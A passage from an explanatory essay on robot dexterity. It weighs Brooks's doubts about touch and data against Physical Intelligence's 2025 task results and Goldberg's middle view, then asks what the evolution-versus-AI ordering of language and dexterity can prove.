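A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light touch, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration by the neuroscientist Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches and took four times as long. She eventually lit one, so touch made the task much easier but was not essential.

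Brooks cites 15 challenges proposed by his colleague Benjie Holson, all of which an eight-year-old can do, such as hanging a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had done several of them, including using a key and washing a greasy pan, but not hanging the shirt. The robots had cameras and simple two-fingered grippers but no sense of touch. This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. However, the company trained the robots on demonstrations of each task, whereas people do such things quickly, reliably and without special practice.

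Folding towels is among the easier tasks for robots. Holson points out that it requires little force, a hand that only opens and closes, and a precision of one to three centimetres. A robot's ability to fold clothes is therefore weak evidence that it could do a mechanic's job.

Goldberg takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, but thinks companies should start with narrow jobs and combine learning with older engineering methods based on geometry and physics, so that robots can collect data while they earn money. Goldberg and Euchner (2026), in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, repeat that robots have only a small amount of high-quality real-world data. Goldberg and Brooks have companies that build robots for specific jobs, and Musk has one that builds humanoids, so all three have a financial interest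 in their forecasts. Brooks's doubts about the next few years seem better supported than his doubts about the next few decades, because data collection is growing quickly and there is no strong reason why touch sensors can't improve.

### What one reversal can prove

Language evolved after dexterity, but engineers reproduced it first, which refutes the simple rule that whatever evolved late will be late in AI. This reversal is much weaker evidence for the opposite rule, that whatever evolved late will come early in AI. Any two abilities would be reversed every time under the opposite rule, and half the time if the order in evolution and the order in AI were unrelated. The reversal therefore favours the opposite rule over no relationship by only two to one, and by less if people chose the example because it was striking.

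Evolutionary age still gives engineers some useful information. If natural selection has improved an ability for hundreds of millions of years, a machine has to be very good to match it, so engineers should expect to need either a great deal of data or much better methods. A late date is harder to interpret. The trait may be simple and have arrived late by chance, or it may depend on a long series of earlier changes that engineers would have to replace. To tell which, they need to know what the ability requires.
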